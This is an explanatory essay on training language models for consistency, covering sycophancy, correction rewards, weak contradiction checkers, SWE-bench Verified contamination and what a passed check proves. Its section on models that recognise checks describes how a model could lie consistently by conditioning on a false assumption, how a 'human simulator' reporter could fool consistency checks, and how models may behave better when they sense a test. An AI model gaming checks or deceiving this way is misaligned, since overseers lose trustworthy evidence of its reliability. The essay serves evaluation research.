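Training a model to resist pressure can also make it ignore evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested resistance to pressure and response to evidence separately. When a model's first answer was right, they suggested a wrong one and asked if it was sure. When its first answer was wrong, they gave it a reference note supporting the right one. They trained some models only to keep right answers under pressure, and others to accept evidence as well.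 The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points.

| Questions | Gave in to pressure, trained to resist | Accepted evidence, trained to resist | Gave in to pressure, trained on both | Accepted evidence, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Arithmetic problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
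| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |

On fact-checking, training a model to resist pressure reduced how often it corrected wrong answers by more percentage points than it reduced how often it abandoned right ones. On obscure facts, the same training improved both rates. Training the model both to resist pressure and to accept corrections removed the conflict on fact-checking but made it give in more often on arithmetic. Qwen3-8B seldom gave in before it was trained to resist pressure, but did so more often on all four sets afterward.

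The same link appears in more capable models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured how often models adopted an answer that differed from their own when it came from a user and when it came from a source described as reliable. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of the users' answers and 27 per cent of the reliable sources' answers, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 looks much better by the usual measure of sycophancy, but it also ignored most of the suggestions it had good reason to accept. Half of all the suggestions were correct. Telling the models not to defer to users lowered both rates.

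Altering a model's activations can have the same effect. Lee found a setting that stopped Qwen3-4B from abandoning right answers, but it also cut the share of errors the model corrected from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent, and overall accuracy did not change. The model had to answer without reasoning first, so it could not have used the challenge to look for mistakes.

Measuring lost corrections requires considering what support a model had for changing its answer. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had got wrong, with a user suggesting the right answer while admitting to being unsure. Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 per cent of these corrections. These low rates may not reflect stubbornness, because a tentative suggestion with no reasons looks the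 same whether it is right or wrong. Shapira and colleagues argue that a change should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. By that standard, a model that rejects a bare suggestion has made a mistake only if it could have found out that the suggestion was right by checking its own work.

### Crediting corrections where the truth is known

Where developers know the correct answers, they can reward good changes and penalise bad ones directly. Rewarding a correct final answer isn't always enough. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini models solve a problem, then told them there might be an error and asked for a second attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved both attempts, but the model soon stopped changing its answers. On the training problems, getting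 the answer right the first time and keeping it earned as much reward as correcting a wrong answer, and was apparently easier to learn.

Their method, SCoRe, has two phases. The first trains the second attempt to be correct while holding the first attempt close to the original model's, so that there are still errors to fix. The second phase trains both attempts and adds a bonus to the second. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the bonus is

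α(r₂ − r₁)

where α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. The model gains α for correcting an error and loses α for spoiling a right answer. A change that leaves correctness unaffected has no bonus or penalty. The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the last two columns as percentages of all problems.

| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled |
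|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong solutions paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Without training, asking the model for a second attempt lowered its accuracy. After SCoRe training, the second attempt raised accuracy, mostly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. Leaving out the bonus cut this gain from 4.4 to 2.6 points, so the bonus accounted for only part of it.

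The bonus creates its own loophole if training applies the total reward to both attempts, because a model could then earn more by making deliberate errors and fixing them. With the ordinary rewards for both attempts included, the total is r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁). When α = 2, two right answers earn 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3. There is no sign of deliberate errors in the mathematics results, where first attempts became more accurate. A developer could close the loophole by using the bonus to train only the second attempt.

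Stengel-Eskin and colleagues instead trained models on equal numbers of examples of resisting wrong arguments and accepting right ones. To create the examples, they had two smaller models debate trivia questions and explored many ways each debate could continue. A reply scored points if it gave the right answer or led to right answers later on. They then trained larger models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B in the "Are you sure?" test, averaged over three runs.

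| Training | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Only accepting right arguments | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Only resisting wrong arguments | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Both | 73.2% | 73.4% |

Measured by stability alone, the model trained only to resist was almost as good as the one trained on both, but it was 30 points less accurate on average. Its accuracy varied enormously between runs, so the average is a poor guide to any single run.

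### Comparing answers on equal information

For questions without known answers, a developer can limit the reward to pairs of answers based on the same information. This requires a record of what the model had each time, including documents, search results and the amount of reasoning it could do. The developer then penalises the model if its answers differ between two fresh sessions with the same material, or between a plain question and the same question with irrelevant pressure added. If the March forecast came before the contractor's announcement and the June forecast after it, the pair doesn't count. Hiding the earlier answer also matters, since the model may otherwise agree with that answer only because it is visible, as Gemma did.

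The developer still has to decide which user messages count as information. "I work for the contractor, and that's wrong" is harder to classify than "I don't think that's right" because it may be a bluff or the best evidence available. If the developer labels such messages as pressure, the model learns to ignore informed users as well as those who are bluffing. As with the majority-vote reward, the model's earlier and later answers can also agree and both be wrong.

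When two answers differ because one followed more reasoning, the developer can treat the more considered answer as a fixed target for the quicker one. In the worked example, this would move the first answers towards 81 per cent accuracy, whereas training the reviewed answers to match the first ones would keep the reviewed answers at 60 per cent. This method helps only if the target answers are more accurate, which a developer could check on questions with known answers. Using the second attempts of the untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash as targets, for example, would have lowered its accuracy from 52.6 towards 41.4 per cent.

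### Asking for a reason

A reward can also permit a change if the model gives a reason for it, such as a new fact or a specific mistake in its earlier working. A model that changes its answer would keep its reward if it writes "the contractor has announced a six-month delay", but not if it only apologises. None of the experiments above tested such a reward. Lee tried a system prompt telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, but it had no measurable effect when replies were limited to 96 tokens.

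The reason has to be checked, because snowballing shows that models can produce false reasons for an answer they have already chosen. As Zhang and colleagues' test suggests, the developer can extract the claim and put it to the model, or preferably to a different one, in a session that doesn't mention the original answer. Checking whether 13 divides 9,677 is easier than deciding whether 9,677 is prime, and checking whether a contractor announced a delay is easier than forecasting when a bridge will open. A true reason can still be too weak to justify the change, so the checker also has to judge how much it matters.

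The requirement to give a reason should also apply when a model keeps its answer. If only changes need a reason, a model can avoid the extra scrutiny by never changing its answers, which is the behaviour the reward was meant to prevent.

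## Models that recognise the checks

In adversarial Goodhart, the model or the people who train it use information about how a check works to pass it. The failures described so far can all occur when the model has no information about the check. For example, the model that answered 1 to every mathematics problem needed no information about the vote.

In a passage quoted in the online post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim and Garrabrant describe an agent that makes its choices knowing how someone else will use the metric. Such an agent can do harm through any of the other three mechanisms (regressional, extremal or causal). For example, a vendor whose customer buys whichever forecaster is most consistent could test hundreds of versions and submit the one that scored best by luck. It could also submit a model that treats every claim as a fair coin, which satisfies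 all ten relations. Or it could add a program that detects negated questions, answers the original question and subtracts the result from 1.

A model that learned to pass a consistency check without recognising it can give exactly the same answers as one that does recognise it, so a consistency score can't be used to distinguish them. The model that recognises the check can behave differently when it expects no check, whereas a blindly learned habit stays the same whether or not anyone is checking. A new kind of check may catch the habit, but a model that acts on knowledge of the check can adapt to the new one if it finds out how it works.

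### Are lies hard to keep consistent?

Consistency checks might seem well suited to catching a dishonest model, for the same reason that lawyers cross-examine witnesses. Fluri and colleagues suggest this use, on the assumption that a model finds it easier to be consistent when it tells the truth. They take the assumption from a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei for debates between AI systems. A lie here means an answer that contradicts what the model's own computations indicate. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

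1. True answers fit together automatically, so an honest model passes without effort.
2. Invented answers fit together only if the model works to keep them aligned.
3. If a tester asks enough questions, that work will fail somewhere.

Failing a consistency check is weak evidence of dishonesty. True statements are consistent with one another, but an honest model can report only what it believes, and its beliefs may conflict. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-4 on Bayes' rule, which requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(B) × P(A given B), and found large violations in 58.8 per cent of cases. They also found inconsistent ratings from the chess engine Leela, which nobody thinks is lying. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of inconsistent ratings by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

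Keeping a false story aligned can also be cheap. Suppose a model has strong evidence that a dam is unsafe and is trying to hide this. Let P stand for the probabilities it would give honestly, and H for the claim that the dam is safe. The model can answer every question A with

F(A) = P(A | H)

The model's answers are its probabilities conditional on the dam being safe. Conditional probabilities obey the same rules as ordinary ones, so these answers satisfy all ten relations. Its answers about the dam, the town below it and next year's insurance claims will all agree. The lie needs only one false assumption, rather than a separate invention for each question. To catch it, a tester needs outside evidence that would be very surprising if the dam were safe, such as an inspection report of cracks.

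Real models make mistakes when they reason from an assumption, so a lie of this kind might contain more violations than honest answers would. This is probably the best remaining reason to use the checks to catch today's models, but better models may not make these mistakes.

The claim about asking enough questions has the same limit, because extra questions only catch liars that make mistakes. If each check had an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing a lie, a liar would pass 500 checks with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. But a model that applies the formula above without error passes every check, however many there are.

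### Answering as a person would

A model that has learned to say what people would believe can also give false answers that are consistent with each other. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this possibility in a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what a camera will show after a series of actions. Another, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal computations to answer people's questions. Developers train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to judge the answers.

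Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into words. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and reports that. If someone steals the diamond and alters the camera too cleverly for a person to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. If the people who label the training data ever make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

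A careful person's beliefs mostly fit together, so a human simulator would pass most consistency checks, such as those on negation and paraphrase. It could do so without recognising the checks or aiming to deceive anyone.

Christiano and colleagues considered whether subtler checks could expose it. A person might compare two nearly identical situations, with obvious tampering in only one, and become suspicious if the reporter mentioned tampering only there. A person could also look for odd patterns across many situations. Suppose an innocent-looking action gives the system a 49 per cent chance of corrupting the camera, and there is a separate 1 per cent chance that the system really protects the diamond. The predictor accounts for these odds, but people who see the action don't know what it does, and they put the chance of tampering at 1 per cent too.

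After this action, the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who sees it looking safe thinks tampering and real safety are equally likely, and the human simulator gives the same odds. The table shows the probabilities over many runs.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something tampered with the camera | 49% | 25% |
| The diamond is really safe | 1% | 25% |
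| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | 0.5% | 6% |

The human simulator's answers imply that tampering and real safety almost never occur together, although nothing in the vault prevents both. This pattern comes from how a person would explain the video, and training could penalise it. But the pattern is only grounds for suspicion, unlike a failed negation check, because two events can be negatively correlated for reasons that people don't understand.

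Once training penalises such patterns, a bad reporter has to play what Christiano and colleagues call the "look consistent game". It could start from a person's answers, use a model of the check to find where they would produce a suspicious correlation, and adjust those answers to cancel it while leaving the predictions about the camera unchanged.

The adjustment takes work because the reporter has to compute the direction of people's mistakes. This seems to require running the predictor on many other situations, and if the tester picks situations at random, there are exponentially many to prepare for. Honest translation might then be the easiest way to pass, but Christiano and colleagues point out a possible shortcut. Suppose a person's model of the world has size N and the predictor's has size 10¹² × N. A model of size 2N might be enough to identify most of the relevant human mistakes,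 and if computation grows with model size, the reporter could run it a million times with far less computation than translating from the predictor would take.

They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth. The example of twenty independent claims, which have a million consistent sets of answers, supports this suspicion. They are much less sure that cheating would be easier than honesty. They call their argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give the direct translator a large advantage. They also rejected any training strategy for which they could describe one plausible failure. The human simulator is therefore a reason not to treat consistency as a guarantee of honesty, but it is only weak evidence of how often training would produce such a model.

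### Looking behind the answers

If a developer can't tell the two reporters apart by their answers, they can look at how the model produces those answers. Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter is consistent. The direct translator's answers are consistent because they reveal a structure that the predictor already has, whereas the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a consistent explanation of the video. Christiano and colleagues admit that they could not yet define a "reason" precisely enough to train on it.

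Training could also defeat proposals to detect human simulation directly. One kind of proposal uses extra tasks that involve predicting human answers, because a human simulator should help with them. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a response to proposals from a competition on the problem, objects that training could produce an obfuscated human simulator. It would still answer as a person would, but its workings would be so scrambled that it did badly on the extra tasks. Unscrambling it could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch.

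*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) continues the work by searching a model's activations for patterns that track the truth even when the model's stated answers are false. The probe that Burns and colleagues trained on negation also reads activations, but the negation check can't distinguish the model's view from a person's, since in both views the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1. On questions too hard for people, a developer might be able to separate the two by looking for the more confident view, since a person would often be unsure where the model was not. This would fail in the vault example, where the person watching the video is confident and wrong.

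### Checkers that miss contradictions

A more ordinary weakness is that the checker may miss contradictions. Developers can compare forecasts by arithmetic, but they usually rely on another language model to find contradictions in prose. Training then rewards answers in which that model finds no contradiction, and these are easier to produce than answers that contain none.

Suppose a model can answer in two styles. When it discusses each option in detail, it contradicts itself in 10 per cent of its responses, and the checker catches nine in ten of these, so 9 per cent of responses receive a penalty. When it writes a brief general paragraph, it contradicts itself in 20 per cent of its responses, but the checker catches only four in ten of these, so 8 per cent receive a penalty. Training will favour the brief style, although it produces contradictions twice as often.

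*CLARity* trained Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions from law and medicine. When the reward depended only on correct answers, the share of legal responses whose reasoning contradicted the final answer rose from 7 to 31 per cent. To prevent this, a second model read the reasoning, listed the options the reasoning supported and compared them with the final answer. The response lost reward if they differed or if the checker could find no clear judgments. The checker had to be able to follow the text but needed no expertise in law or medicine.

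Very small models missed most inconsistencies. Of those identified by the much larger DeepSeek-V3, a checker with 7 billion parameters detected 94 per cent, one with 1.5 billion detected 40 per cent, and one with 0.5 billion detected 21 per cent. Training with the 1.5-billion-parameter checker led to simpler, more superficial responses, which a weak checker can parse easily.

The 7-billion-parameter checker had problems too when used from the start. Responses became much shorter, and more of them gave a general verdict without discussing the options, even on questions that needed analysis. *CLARity* hypothesises that the trained model was hiding complex reasoning to avoid penalties. Blind optimisation explains the results just as well, since short responses would become more common simply by earning more reward.

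The remedy was to train in two stages. In the first, on 500 questions, the model earned reward for judging one option at a time, whether or not its answer was right. This made its reasoning easier to check. The second stage dropped that reward and instead rewarded correct answers and agreement between reasoning and answer. The full method also broke easy questions into separate statements and regrouped the statements into harder questions. The table gives averages over law and medicine.

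| Training | Final answer correct | Reasoning matches the answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 61.1% | 75.3% | 51.4% |
| Two stages with a checker | 59.3% | 91.6% | 56.0% |
| Two stages, plus regrouped questions | 61.3% | 91.8% | 58.9% |

DeepSeek-V3 judged the consistency in these tests, so the improvement went beyond satisfying the smaller checker. But the 7.5-point accuracy gain that *CLARity* reports comes from the last column, and final answers on their own hardly improved. On the legal questions, 91.1 per cent of wrong answers had matching reasoning with the full method, compared with 58.4 per cent after training on correct answers alone. Human experts rated the reasoning slightly more correct, at 3.5 out of 5 instead of 3.3, but they read only a sample of 50 responses.

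### Noticing a test

A model that could tell when it was being checked could exploit the check more selectively. Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have reported that some advanced models write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, and that some behave better when they do. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what causes a model's behaviour, and these reports mostly concern tests of safety and honesty. No well-known demonstration shows a model recognising a consistency check and changing its answers because of it.

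There is some evidence that a model could use knowledge of how a check works to pass it, though not always. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to begin each answer by writing the opposite question and then to answer both together, so that separate sessions would work through the same pair of questions. The share of negation checks that missed by more than 0.2 fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent. A similar instruction to rewrite each question in a standard form did not help with paraphrases, where the share of such failures rose from 12.5 to 14.4 per cent, partly because the model did not always arrive at the same standard form.

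Considering the opposite question is a good habit for a forecaster, and a model that always did so would not be cheating. But if a model did it only when a question looked like part of a test, its score would misrepresent its everyday answers. Many consistency questions are easy to spot. For example, few users ask for the probability that one event will happen and another won't, given a third.

Christiano and colleagues warned in 2021 that a sufficiently powerful model would probably be able to tell whether an input could have come from its training set, and might behave very differently on inputs that could not. For example, a model trained on consistency checks could answer carefully only when a question resembles those checks.

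A developer could test for this by asking the same related questions twice, once in the usual benchmark format and once within ordinary requests, such as help planning a trip or a budget. More violations in the ordinary requests would be a warning sign, but the extra detail might also make the questions harder. Including questions with known answers in both formats would help separate the two explanations. If accuracy stays the same while violations rise, difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

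## What a passed check shows after training

Training on a consistency check can remove most of its diagnostic value, meaning how much its result should change one's belief that a model's answers are correct. For a passed check, this depends on the likelihood ratio

P(pass | the model is reliable) / P(pass | the model is unreliable)

By Bayes' theorem, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is reliable by the ratio of the pass rate among reliable models to the pass rate among unreliable ones. If both kinds pass equally often, the ratio is 1 and a pass gives no information about reliability. A tester can define "reliable" to suit the purpose, for example as having a Brier score below 0.15.

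### An invented example

Suppose a tester has 1,000 forecasting models, half of them reliable. (The numbers here are invented.) A model passes if its total violation is below a fixed limit. Before anyone trains on the check, 90 per cent of the reliable models and 30 per cent of the unreliable ones pass. After training, the rates are 99 and 95 per cent.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
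| Reliable models that pass | 450 of 500 | 495 of 500 |
| Unreliable models that pass | 150 of 500 | 475 of 500 |
| A pass favours reliability by | 3 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |
| Chance that a model that passes is reliable | 75% | 51% |
| A failure favours unreliability by | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Chance that a model that fails is unreliable | 88% | 83% |
| Models that fail | 400 | 30 |

Before training, a pass raises the probability that a model is reliable from 50 to 75 per cent. After training, a pass raises it only to 51 per cent, so passing gives a customer almost no reason to choose a model. Even if every reliable model passed, their pass rate would be only 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times that of the unreliable models, 95 per cent of which now pass.

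More passes would help only if they were independent. Likelihood ratios multiply, so 27 independent passes at 1.04 to 1 each would provide slightly more evidence than one pass did before training. But a model that has learned to subtract its first answer from 1 will pass all 27 negation checks, so those passes are not independent.

The table assumes that training leaves half the models unreliable. If training made 80 per cent of them reliable, a model that passed would have an 80.7 per cent chance of being reliable. A customer would then be right to trust it, but mainly because most models are reliable, since the pass would raise the chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

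### Why failures keep more of their value

In the example, a failure still favours unreliability by 5 to 1, not much less than the original 7 to 1. But failures are now rare, and the check exposes only 25 of the 500 unreliable models, down from 350.

A violation still proves that at least one answer is wrong, whatever these ratios are. Testers can therefore still use the check to find faults, although they may have to search harder for them, but it loses most of its use for certifying models.

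The proof requires the check to be sound. Fluri and colleagues generated some of their paraphrases automatically, and they acknowledge that a few may describe different events despite their manual review. Such mistakes make up a larger share of apparent violations as real violations become rarer. Suppose one check in a hundred is faulty and makes correct answers look inconsistent. If models really violate 20 checks in a hundred, about one apparent violation in 21 is false, but if training cuts real violations to one in a hundred, about half are false.

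Each violation still proves an error, but it is less clear what a failure implies about the model as a whole. The 5 to 1 ratio holds only if unreliable models still fail more often than reliable ones, and training could reverse this. A model that treats every claim as an independent fair coin flip passes every check, while a good forecaster with slightly noisy answers sometimes fails. If many models in the pool hedge this way, a failure could be mild evidence that a model is reliable.

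Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) report measured results for single answers in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, then repeated each question in altered forms, such as reworded, translated or with the options in a different order. They did not train any models. In the table, an answer counts as consistent if it scored at least 0.8 on their agreement measure, which runs from 0 to 1.

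| | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 19,579 | 1,577 |
| Wrong answers | 1,213 | 801 |

About 92.5 per cent of the right answers pass, but so do 60.2 per cent of the wrong ones. A right answer is therefore only 1.5 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, while a wrong answer is 5.3 times as likely to fail as a right one. Keeping only the consistent answers raises accuracy from 91.3 to 94.2 per cent, which is a useful gain, but most of the errors remain. Raising the threshold to perfect agreement only reduces the share of all answers that are consistent but wrong from 5.24 to 5.05 per cent.

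About two-thirds of the inconsistent answers in this data are right. This fits the 5.3 to 1 ratio because right answers were more than ten times as common as wrong ones overall. Inconsistency shows that at least one of the answers to a question and its variants is wrong, but the error may be in the answer to a variant.

### Improvement or learning the check

A pass rate can rise because the model has improved or because it has learned the check. The pass rate alone can't tell a developer which has happened. If r is the share of reliable models, and a and b are the pass rates of reliable and unreliable ones, then

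overall pass rate = ra + (1 − r)b

In the invented example, the overall pass rate after training is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.97. The rate would also be 0.97 if training had made every model reliable and reliable models passed 97 per cent of the time. We therefore can't work out from the overall rate alone what share of models is reliable, or how often reliable and unreliable models each pass.

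The same ambiguity appeared when Wilson and colleagues compared training on true labels with training on majority votes. The majority-vote reward rose almost as fast in the model trained on true labels as in the model trained to optimise that reward. Judged by that reward alone, the two models would have looked similarly successful, although training on true labels had improved the model's most common answers far more.

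Accuracy on questions with known answers shows whether the model has improved. To find out whether the check still works, a developer also needs to measure how strongly violations are linked to errors. The simplest way is to fill in a table like the one for the finance questions before and after training, using the same questions both times. If right and wrong answers pass at nearly the same rate after training, a pass is no longer useful evidence that an answer is right, even if accuracy has gone up.

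In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) made both measurements on a model that reads charts. Their program drew the same data in eight styles, so the correct answer was known and should have been the same in every style. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own majority answers for five types of chart, and also tested it on two other types, pie charts and charts with a logarithmic axis. They repeated the experiment five times, with different random seeds or newly generated charts.

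| Type of chart | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | −11.4 to +1.0 | −0.124 to −0.014 |
| Not used in training | −18.8 to −8.4 | +0.009 to +0.100 |

Accuracy here is for a single drawing of each chart, and AUROC measures how well agreement across the drawings ranks right majority answers above wrong ones. On the charts used in training, this ranking got worse in all five runs, so agreement became a poorer guide to correctness. On the other charts, the model's answers agreed more across drawings and were less accurate in every run, yet the ranking improved. A developer who measured only the ranking on those charts would have missed the drop in accuracy. AUROC can rise while accuracy falls because it compares right answers with wrong ones, regardless of how many there are of each.

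Khanbayov and Kurban tested one model with one chart generator, and the size of the losses varied a lot between runs. They also note that Kaya and others reported gains from a related method on natural images. Khanbayov and Kurban's experiment shows that agreement training can weaken the link, but not that it always does.

They also prove a result about when agreement is enough to certify an answer. Let p be the probability that the model gives the right answer, and suppose no single wrong answer takes more than 1/L of the remaining probability. The leading wrong answer then has a probability of at most

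(1 − p)/L ≤ 1/L

With enough samples, an answer that more than 1/L of them give must therefore be right. If L is 2, a simple majority is enough. If L is 1, all the wrong samples can give the same answer, so even unanimous agreement doesn't show that an answer is right. L is always 1 for yes/no questions. For other questions, training on agreement can push L towards 1 by concentrating the errors. Among the questions where the majority was wrong, Khanbayov and Kurban found median values of L between 1.33 and 1.50 in three models before this training. Agreement of 67 to 75 per cent would be enough at those values, but not on the questions where L was lower.

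After training, almost every answer may be highly consistent, so a developer should also measure how well consistency predicts correctness among highly consistent answers. The link can be very weak in that group. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) took answers that instruction-tuned models had given with at least 95 per cent confidence and tested whether agreement among ten samples separated the right ones from the wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

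Measuring the link between passing and being right also takes more data after training. If right answers pass 90 per cent of the time and wrong ones 30 per cent, a dozen or so of each is usually enough to detect the difference. If the rates are 99 and 95 per cent, a developer needs about 280 of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A model that is right nine times in ten would have to answer about 2,800 labelled questions to produce 280 wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample before relying on a consistency filter in a new field. That is sensible for an ordinary model, but a small sample may not be enough for one trained on the check.

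Adding a second automatic score doesn't replace these labels if it depends on the same features as the reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal model on a reward for surface features and used another score to detect when the model was overdoing them. The detector failed because it shared features with the reward. Its score ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 before training, but afterwards it was close to 0.99 for nearly every answer, and almost all the answers were wrong. Accuracy fell on all 16 legal tasks and reached zero on nine.

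### The case of SWE-bench Verified

Questions with known answers can also lose their value if the model has seen the answers. A well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads the report and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes tests that the model can't see. AI developers widely used the score to show progress.

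OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, but models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. Each model could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact wording from the description for some problems.

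Details memorized from training helped models pass some tests. For example, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, "edit_only", that the problem description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. Passing the tests for a problem like this is better evidence of memory than of programming skill.

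A failure had also become weaker evidence that a model's fix was wrong. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct fixes. The faulty problems make up about 16 per cent of the full set, so a model with no memory of the fixes would have struggled to score much above 84 per cent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

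As in the invented example, scores in this case kept rising while a high score became weaker evidence of ability. But the cause was different, because the problems and fixes were public and models could absorb them from ordinary training data without any developer making the score a target. OpenAI could also look for direct evidence of this, since a model that recites a fix word for word has almost certainly seen it. A similar search would find nothing in a model that has learned to make two probabilities sum to 1, because it has no answer to recite.

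A failed consistency check is stronger evidence of an error than a failed software test, because a correct program can fail a badly written test, whereas correct answers can't violate a sound consistency relation. After training, though, a passed consistency check is less informative than a passed software test. New, private programming problems would remove the advantage of having memorised old fixes, but a model that had learned the negation relation would keep its advantage on new negation questions. Developers therefore need to keep some relations out of training and use them for evaluation.

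## Whether training on some relations improves others

A developer can train and test a model on only a finite list of relations, but wants all its answers to be consistent with one another. If training on negation also improves conjunction, the model may have changed how it arrives at its answers. If only negation improves, the model has probably just learned to pass the negation check. Fluri and colleagues wrote that improvements that carried over to other checks would be "excellent news", because testers could then have some confidence in a limited set of checks.

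A model trained on the negation check might learn to assign every question a probability of 0.5, which also passes six of Paleka and colleagues' other nine checks. That would look like transfer from negation to other relations, so a tester has to measure accuracy too.

An untrained relation may also fail to improve because it is harder to satisfy. Fluri and colleagues counted strong violations, those above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. From GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4, the share of strong violations fell from 52.6 to 10.9 per cent for negation and from 30.8 to 12.5 per cent for paraphrase, but only from 68.6 to 58.8 per cent for Bayes' rule. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that larger models in three families often satisfied transitivity and implication less well than smaller ones. If relations don't improve together when models improve in general, we shouldn't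 expect them always to do so when we train on only some of them.

### The prompting experiment

Fluri and colleagues used prompting as a simple stand-in for training, to see how each prompt affected the relations it did not target. The negation prompt made the model answer each question together with its opposite, and the paraphrase prompt made it restate the question in a standard form. The table gives the share of strong violations.

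| Model and prompt | Negation (175 pairs) | Paraphrase (104 questions) | Bayes' rule (51 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original prompt | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, negation prompt | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, paraphrase prompt | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4, original prompt | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, paraphrase prompt | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |

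By their reading, the negation prompt improved consistency on negation in both models, made it slightly worse on paraphrase and did not significantly change it on Bayes' rule. They called this "a small bit of evidence" that improving results on one check need not improve consistency in general.

That caution seems right. With the negation prompt, GPT-4's strong negation violations fell from 19 to 5, while its paraphrase violations rose from 13 to 18 and its Bayes' rule violations from 30 to 35. If we treat the two runs as separate samples, chance would produce increases this large about a third of the time for either relation. The Bayes' rule violation rate rose by nearly ten percentage points, compared with an eight-point fall for negation, but that rise comes from only five more sets of questions. In GPT-3.5-turbo, the same prompt reduced Bayes' rule violations.

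The paraphrase prompt increased GPT-3.5-turbo's violations of the relation it targeted but reduced violations of the other two. A new prompt changes a model's answers in many ways, so an improvement on other relations may have nothing to do with the one the developer was trying to teach. Training has the same problem, so an experiment on transfer needs a control.

Prompting also does not change the model's parameters, so this experiment is weak evidence about training. The models it tested are from 2023, but more recent models still show uneven effects. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how consistently GPT-5.4 answered reworded logic problems. Its consistency was 86 per cent for propositional logic but 50 per cent for nested negation, as in "it is not the case that X is not Y". Prompting for explicit reasoning helped mainly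 with nested negation and conditional fallacies, and introduced a new failure on problems with quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some").

### From one misleading cue to others

The best evidence of transfer comes from bias-augmented consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues later used against sycophancy. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5-turbo to give the same reasoning and answer whether or not a user had suggested an answer. They then tested it on new sets of questions with eight other cues not used in the training.

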